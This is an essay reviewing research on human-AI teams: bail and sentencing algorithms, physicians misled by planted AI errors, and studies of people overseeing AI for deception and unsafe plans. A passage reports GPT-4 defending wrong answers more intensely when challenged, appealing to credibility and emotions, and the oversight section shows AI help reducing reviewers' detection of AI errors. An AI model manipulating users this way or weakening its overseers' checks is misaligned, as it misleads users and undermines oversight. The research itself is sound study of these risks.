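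This uncertainty is a reason not to give everyone the same assistance, but it also complicates routing. A rule based on the average radiologist will send some cases to people who are worse at them than the AI. Still, choosing between the AI alone and a radiologist alone requires less information, because a hospital needs to know only how accurate each radiologist is, not how they respond to advice.

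### Splitting one task into parts

An organisation can divide a single task between a person and an AI instead of assigning whole cases to one or the other. Suppose that a task has two steps and fails if either step goes wrong. The person succeeds at the first step 95% of the time and at the second 70%, while the AI's figures are the reverse. Either working alone completes about 67% of the tasks (95% × 70%). If each does the step it does better, together they complete about 90% (95% × 95%). Handing work over can introduce new mistakes, but these would have to spoil more than a quarter of the otherwise successful tasks to cancel the gain.

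Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* recommends dividing creative work so that people supply the judgment and machines do the production. The recommendation goes beyond the evidence, because the few experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis that divided tasks in advance were inconclusive.

In diagnosis, having the AI read only the X-ray and the doctor judge only the clinical history could prevent them from counting the same evidence twice. If the odds of disease started at 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 4 from the image and 3 from the history would raise them to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Multiplying the ratios would be correct if the image and the history were independent among patients with the disease and among those without it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this arrangement, since their radiologists always saw the X-ray. Dividing the evidence would also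 prevent a radiologist from using the history to decide where to look on the image.

Another possibility is to have people judge the case and a formula combine their judgment with the AI's. The radiologist would estimate a probability without seeing the AI's estimate, and the formula would weigh the two, allowing for the evidence they share. The radiologists' unaided estimates contained enough information for such a formula to outperform the AI. But people who know that a formula will discount their estimates may exaggerate them to get the result they want, and neither experiment tested how people would respond. In fact-checking, the best formula for combining people's estimates with GPT-4o's was only about as accurate as the simpler rule of letting the AI decide when it was confident and sending the other cases to people.

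## The case for letting the AI decide alone

Routing still leaves people some of the cases. If the AI is more accurate than people on all of them, it may be better to leave people none. In the 100-case example, the AI alone got 75 answers right. The weaker team got 74, and its human member spent ten hours reviewing the cases at six minutes each. Dropping that review would improve the result and free the reviewer for other work. Supporters of letting the AI decide alone would also drop a review that changes almost nothing, because it takes time and lets people believe that someone has properly checked the decision.

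In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA for letting AI decide alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, and they think doctors who check an AI that outperforms them will probably make its results worse. They rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. They concede that most of the evidence for AI's superiority over doctors comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

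### Meehl's argument and the broken leg

The argument is older than modern AI. In his 1954 book, Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a statistical formula predicts better when both have the same information and the question has only a few possible answers, as with whether a prisoner will break parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

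Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to break parole, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. The score was right 51% of the time, and it classified every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later research mostly supported Meehl's conclusion. Recht cites a 2000 review of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. Formulas did clearly better in 46% of them, experts in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close.

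Recht thinks that this result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose that 30% of prisoners with the same recorded history reoffend. Predicting that none of them will is right 70% of the time. An expert who predicts that a random 30% of them will reoffend is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The same holds for forecasts that give a probability. If a share *q* of the group reoffends and the forecaster gives everyone in it the probability *p*, the average squared error is

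*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and past records are a good guide to that rate as long as future prisoners behave like past ones.

An expert can outperform the formula only by using facts it leaves out, such as the broken leg that keeps the professor from the cinema in Meehl's example. Meehl accepted that such exceptions exist, but he doubted that people could be trusted to recognise them. He proposed recording how often people were right when they overrode the formula.

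Suppose that over 100 Fridays the professor stays at home 10 times, including 5 because of a broken leg. A formula that always predicts the cinema is right 90 times. A friend who overrules it only for the broken leg is right 95 times. If the friend also overrules it on 20 other Fridays because the professor looks tired, and the professor stays at home on only 2 of those, the friend is right 79 times. Meehl would ignore a friend with that record, since "always the actuary will have the final word". He still thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions.

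### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts offer a large test of Meehl's argument. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and many judges see a risk score they are free to overrule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that most of these scores rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Typical inputs are age and criminal record.

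Meehl's test requires counting how often overrides turn out to be right. But a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing or committed a crime only if the judge released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80, 8 commit misconduct, which here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. Nobody can observe what the other 20 would have done, so the court's records are the same in every row of this table.

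| Detained people who would have committed misconduct | Misconduct if the court had followed the score | Effect of the judge's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 8 of 100 | Prevented nothing |
| 2 of 20 | 10 of 100 | Prevented 2 cases, the same as detaining 20 people at random |
| 12 of 20 | 20 of 100 | Prevented 12 cases |

A researcher who assumed that the detained people were as risky as the released ones would choose the middle row and conclude that the judge had no skill. That conclusion would be badly wrong if the judge had detained people for threatening a witness, which the score did not take into account. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

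### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% of its recommendations overall.

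The court assigned cases to judges effectively at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone to estimate the misconduct rate among all defendants, including those the real judges detained. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates.

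The study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge could therefore do better or worse than the algorithm only by disagreeing with it about which defendants were riskier, not simply by being more lenient.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

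A rough calculation from the averages shows how judges could do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 cases per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have led to an estimated 14.7 cases. Detaining 17 of every 100 defendants therefore prevented about 1.5 cases, while detaining 17 at random would have prevented about 2.5.

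The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7 could be about two points too high or too low, and the 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance runs from roughly 41% to 97%. The interval for the share who did worse than the algorithm starts at about 78%. Both results depend on extending the trend correctly, although several other ways of extending it gave similar answers. Without using the random assignment of cases, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

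Other research on bail gives more qualified support to automation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a machine-learning algorithm could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or detention by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He found that replacing judges' decisions was clearly beneficial in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes, but whether to replace all their decisions depended on the relative weight given to misconduct and detention.

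### Risk scores in sentencing

A more accurate score is not enough to improve decisions if judges don't follow it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where the legislature wanted a risk score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the researchers detected no overall fall in imprisonment and no improvement in public safety. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

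The researchers also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The legislature wanted this outcome, and judges' discretion prevented it. However, the simulation is weaker evidence than the bail study because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The researcher who chose the middle row of the table made the same assumption.

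### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment by showing it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues described the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first field experiment of its kind. The score came with a recommendation for or against cash bail, money a defendant must deposit before release.

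Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose that each half has 100 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 70 without bail, and 15 of them commit new crimes. With the score, the judge releases 72 without bail, and 15 of them commit new crimes. Because the two halves are alike on average, the number of defendants asked for bail who would have committed crimes if released without it must also be the same in both. The judge therefore made two fewer needless demands for bail with the score, even though nobody knows how many there were in total.

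In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

No group in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, so the researchers calculated the range of results consistent with the data. The outcome was missing only where the score pointed to release without bail and the judge demanded bail, which happened in fewer than one case in ten. Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to needless demands for bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For non-white defendants, it would also have led to significantly more errors in total. Llama 3, a language model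 from 2024, also made harsher decisions than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant.

Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge if needlessly demanding bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, their data don't show which is better. In a longer preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) put this threshold at only 0.35 for violent crime, so the judge was preferable even if needless bail was much less bad than releasing someone who commits a violent crime.

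The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found no benefit. There was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the score distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants. They also estimate that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even a perfect score could have achieved little.

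The Wisconsin trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues tested different scores in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. In Wisconsin, the score came with its own cut-off for demanding bail. A score that ranked people well but had too strict a cut-off could pass the first test and fail the second. The Wisconsin score was not more accurate than the judge, so the trial doesn't refute the view that a more accurate AI should decide alone. It does show that a court needs to test the score and cut-off it plans to use.

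### What discretion can add

The 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm are evidence that discretion can add information. Their success was probably not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second. They overruled the algorithm about as often as other judges, and for apparently similar defendants, but they seem to have used facts outside the score differently. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

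A court that wanted only the better judges to overrule the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for this. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did better, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The court could instead add the useful facts to the algorithm. That would work for common facts such as homelessness, but a fact as rare as a broken leg may never appear in the records often enough to estimate its effect.

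Judges may also have aims that the score leaves out. A score that predicts reoffending can't determine how much punishment someone deserves. A judge might give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because young people are less to blame for their actions, even though youth raises the predicted risk. Stevenson and Doleac think such aims explain some of the departures they observed. But their results, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report them, also show that judges departed from the recommendations to give Black defendants longer sentences, which no legitimate aim would justify.

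This reply is weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. To check whether judges were concentrating on the most serious kinds of misconduct, the researchers also weighted each kind by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Judges may use discretion to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges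 expect less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation.

### Who may decide about a person's liberty

Even if a score were more accurate than every judge, that would not settle whether it should determine who is detained. A detained person can reasonably ask for the reasons, dispute them and hold someone responsible for a mistake. In a talk, Imai (2025) noted that people may want "someone, rather than something" to be accountable, even where human decisions are worse.

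There is also an old objection to judging individuals by group statistics. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered a similar objection in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique in this sense, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill's answer supports using statistics to make predictions, but it doesn't show that a prediction about a group is reason enough to lock up one of its members, who may never have committed another crime.

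Automation also can't remove human judgment entirely. Someone has to choose the risk at which the court detains people, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this is a choice about values. Compared with a 45% cut-off, a 20% cut-off detains more people who would have done no harm but releases fewer who go on to do harm. If the score decides alone, that choice passes from judges to whoever sets the cut-off.

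Supporters of automation can answer that this would be an improvement. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so a person's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty. A legislature could debate a single cut-off in public and apply it to everyone. Judges there usually decided before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions. The argument from legitimacy strongly supports hearings in which defendants can dispute the facts and a judge can change the result, but it gives little support to a brief hearing that merely announces a decision.

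### Conditions for letting the AI decide

The case for letting the AI decide alone depends first on measurable outcomes. Fully automating bail decisions would make outcomes harder to measure, because nobody could observe how the defendants the algorithm always detained would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate those outcomes only because judges disagreed with one another. A fully automated court would have to release some high-risk defendants at random to learn whether the algorithm was still right about them.

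Letting the AI decide alone also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Recht warns that prediction rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk assessments can stay in use for decades without an update. A court that stopped reviewing individual cases would still need people to monitor the algorithm's results.

People must also agree on the objective. This is easier for bail than for sentencing, because the law may name a single aim for bail. Finally, errors should be reversible. An email program can safely sort spam on its own because the user can retrieve a message from the spam folder, but a court can't undo time someone has already spent in jail.

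Adjusting insulin doses comes closer to meeting these conditions. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients receiving standard care from physicians. Blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose is working, doctors and patients agree on the target, and the next dose can correct a small error. But a large overdose can cause serious harm before anyone corrects it, so a safe system would still need to limit how much the AI can change each dose.

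## Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

A person who reviews an AI's answers can improve on them only by replacing wrong answers with right ones. The four views on design differ largely over how often people can do this. Explanations and second opinions are meant to help people spot the AI's mistakes. Routing depends less on this ability, and the case for letting the AI decide alone is strongest if people lack it entirely.

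Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people can tell when the AI is wrong. In the 100-case example, the AI gets 25 cases wrong. The person working alone is right on 15 of those (60%), while the weaker team is right on only 3 (12%). A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see the team score four points higher than the unaided person, even though its reviewers had almost stopped catching the AI's errors.

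Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Let *w* be the reviewers' accuracy on those cases and *r* their accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *w*.

When the AI is rarely wrong, *w* has little effect on overall accuracy. If *e* is 5%, a fall in *w* from 60% to 12% lowers overall accuracy by only 2.4 points, and a rise in *r* from 90% to 93% would more than offset it. Researchers who want to know whether review works therefore have to report accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets wrong.

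### A consulting problem built to defeat GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper about an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They used "jagged frontier" to mean that an AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The journal Organization Science published the study in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

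The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release, all of which GPT-4 did well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier assessment improved by 43%, and those above average improved by 17%.

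The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The task was "designed so that GPT-4 would make an error", according to the paper as quoted by MIT Sloan. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers by 19 percentage points.

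The introduction to prompts did not protect consultants, although chance could explain the difference between the two GPT-4 groups. Graders gave higher ratings to recommendations from consultants with GPT-4, even when those recommendations named the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by their quality would have had trouble noticing that more of them were wrong.

Most consultants with GPT-4 found the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that professionals accept whatever an AI tells them. It also can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers looked for a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. A newer model might solve this problem easily and fail at another.

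### When consultants challenged the model

Follow-up research led by Steven Randazzo looked at how BCG consultants had worked with GPT-4. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three styles, based on nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model. Cyborgs worked with it continuously, questioning and extending its output. Centaurs kept control of the work and used the model only for particular parts. Self-automators handed most of the work over. About 60% of the consultants were cyborgs and 14% were centaurs, according to On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026), which leaves about a quarter as self-automators. Consultants chose their own style, so any difference in their results could reflect the kind of person who chose each style rather than the style itself.

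Questioning the model, as the cyborgs did throughout, helps people catch errors only if the replies are informative, and GPT-4's often weren't. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports on research with 244 BCG consultants in which the model answered challenges with stronger arguments instead of reconsidering, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Walsh reports in an article for MIT Sloan that when 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output, it defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed. It appealed to logic, to its own credibility and to the user's emotions. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that it also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

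This behaviour seems to contradict the trial by Everett and colleagues, where GPT-4 tended to repeat the diagnoses that physicians had typed in. The model may follow an opinion it receives at the start but defend an analysis it has already written, which would explain both results. Either way, the person learns little about whether the answer is right. A defence is evidence that an answer is right only if the model defends right answers more often than wrong ones. If it defends 90% of both, a consultant who challenges it and reads a long, confident reply should be as doubtful as before.

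Walsh recommends that employees check the output outside the chat and that organisations use separate AI agents to judge it. An outside check avoids the problem because a spreadsheet or an interview transcript doesn't change when someone questions the model. However, the research describes conversations with a 2023 model. It did not randomly assign some consultants to argue with the model and others to check its sources, so it can't show how many more errors an outside check would catch.

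### Physicians and planted errors

A good AI makes few mistakes, so researchers who want to study how people respond to wrong advice often write the mistakes themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

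| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

AI training does not seem to be enough either. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial Bihorac described of physicians with 20 hours of AI training. The training had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside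 their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted a serious error into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

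These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given bad advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The advice therefore seems to have lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points in those cases. Some answered correctly because they never read the advice.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. If physicians would have got 62% of the three cases right on their own, the bad advice did them no harm, and they only missed the help that the other group received. The drop may well reflect overreliance, but the trial can't show how much of it does. The mammogram figures have the same limitation.

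*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tried to make planted errors easier to notice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each recommendation that showed its average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

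This result is encouraging for people who want to show more about the AI's answer, but planted errors may make the method look better than it is. Other models may easily recognise an error that a researcher writes into a sound recommendation. If ChatGPT makes its own mistake because a case is misleading, three other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. The trial also had no group in which the software rejected recommendations that the three models rated poorly, so we can't tell whether the physicians added anything to the traffic light.

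### Physicians who could see the results

In most of these experiments, people had to find an error by studying a single case. A doctor who uses the same system for months can also judge it by what happens to the patients. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use patient outcomes this way.

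Physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

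| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low in sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works** (70% recover with it, 20% without) | | | |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug does nothing** (70% recover either way) | | | |
| Share of patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

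In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and thought it worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how much they followed the labels.

The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label got the drug, compared with 17 of the other 30. About 19 patients in the favoured group would recover, compared with 14 in the other. Someone who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. To find the mistake, a physician had to set aside the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

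That comparison is hard to make when cases arrive one by one. Berger and colleagues found that feedback was associated with better results from human-AI pairs, but these experiments suggest that feedback may not be enough if people follow the AI's advice when deciding which cases to learn from. A hospital could do better by having software keep the tally and compare treated patients across the labels.

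Vinas and colleagues point out that deference may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them that the system might be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a related experiment with 175 students, found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up. The physicians were also online participants who reported their own profession. But the ratings are hard to excuse as deference, because the physicians were asked how well the drug had worked and had just seen it make no difference.

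### People who check AI for safety problems

AI developers also rely on people to catch mistakes, and they call this work oversight. Overseers rate answers that developers use to train models, and they check whether a model has lied or planned something dangerous. Their reviews need to be accurate, because an overseer who accepts a model's errors may help train them into its successor.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 191 items for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. People improved mainly because they adopted good suggestions. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

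In the other kind of help, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was low. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required searching and 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not change on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

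In 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues ran a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Participants judged, for example, whether a model had deceived someone, whether a plan for a robot was safe, or which of two replies a person had preferred. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

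Unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different items. Both were right on about 50% of items, only the people on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22%. A perfect chooser, who always picked the right answer when either had it, would have scored 78%. People also differed from the models more than the models differed from each other. On items the researchers had set aside for testing, a perfect chooser between people and either model would have scored 78–79%, compared with 75% for one choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

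The researchers then gave people help. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. Another worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini, many with answers already filled in. A few figures in the next table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | AI errors that people got right, per 100 items |
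|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Sonnet** | | | | |
| Unaided | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 12.7 |
| With candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 7.1 |
| **Compared with Gemini** | | | | |
| Unaided | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| With smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 8.0 |

With Gemini's help, people were more accurate overall but answered correctly far less often when Gemini was wrong. An organisation that chose its review process by overall accuracy would adopt this help and lose about two fifths of the possible corrections. The help could also be dangerous, because people recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided but only 84.9% with smaller questions and 81.2% with candidate answers. They missed nearly twice as many unsafe plans with candidate answers as they did unaided.

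Sometimes Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list of candidate answers was right. Among people who then picked from the list, only 11% chose the right answer on questions about lying and 16% on questions about which reply someone preferred. Choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. People didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, seems to have looked best to them too.

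People had little to add on the smaller questions. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no question blank. The design was supposed to send people the parts that were difficult for the AI, but most of the time they were reviewing answers it had already completed.

The researchers also tried using rules to choose between the human and AI answers, testing 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of always using the human answers or always using the AI answers, whichever was better. The confidence scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough for the rules to close this gap. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer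 than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the human judges, the figure was 64%. Calibration did not necessarily improve these figures.

### How much the evidence can bear

In the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, AI help made people more accurate where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, people in the earlier study did slightly better with help, though perhaps by chance, and people in the later study did much worse. The earlier study gave help only on questions where the AI had low confidence. People found those questions hard too, so they would have answered few of them correctly without help.

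The later study also can't prove that the help caused the decline. The researchers collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have taken part in each. Only 11 people judged all the robot plans unaided, compared with 21 who saw candidate answers and 43 who worked through smaller questions. A few unusually careful people could explain some of the difference on unsafe plans.

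The comparison on factual questions is also weakened because the models that supplied the help could not search the web, but the unaided people may have. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.3 points lower when people saw candidate answers, perhaps because they trusted the list instead of searching. Searching can't explain the result on robot plans, where the instructions prohibited outside help. The researchers also found that some early data had about seven judges per question in the unaided condition and three in the others. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this imbalance reversed the apparent effect of help until the researchers removed the extra data.

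The share of items on which people could correct the AI is probably higher in this study than in everyday use. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, and they excluded several safety tests because models already scored about 95% on them. If an AI is wrong on only 5% of cases and unaided people get 36.7% of those right, they could correct fewer than 2 cases in 100. The 36.7% figure may also change, since the errors that remain as an AI improves could be easier or harder for people to see.

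The share of cases with planted errors also affects how much accuracy people lose overall. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the cases contained an error, and in the mammogram study 12 of the last 40 did. If bad advice lowers accuracy by 29 points wherever it appears, as the trial's figures suggest, physicians lose about 14 points overall when half the cases contain an error. When only one case in twenty does, they lose about 1.4 points, and good advice on the other nineteen could easily make up for that.

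But rare errors may be harder to catch. A reviewer who has approved 200 good answers in a row may stop checking, while someone who finds a mistake in every second case has reason to be suspicious. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation in which people monitored a system less well when they were busy and trusted it most. Studies that plant frequent errors could therefore overstate both the total harm and how well people would spot mistakes at work.

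The BCG experiment and the two oversight studies avoid part of this problem, because the models made the errors themselves. Like the planted-error trials, they found that under at least some designs, AI advice makes people more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. None of them measured how often professionals, in their own work, catch AI errors that arise naturally and at their usual rate.

### An experiment that could settle it

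A better experiment would choose cases without regard to how the AI performed on them, and would use the AI's actual mistakes. It would randomly assign professionals to work unaided or with one of several designs for AI assistance, and record the AI's own accuracy. The main result would be the professionals' accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, reported alongside their accuracy on cases it gets right.

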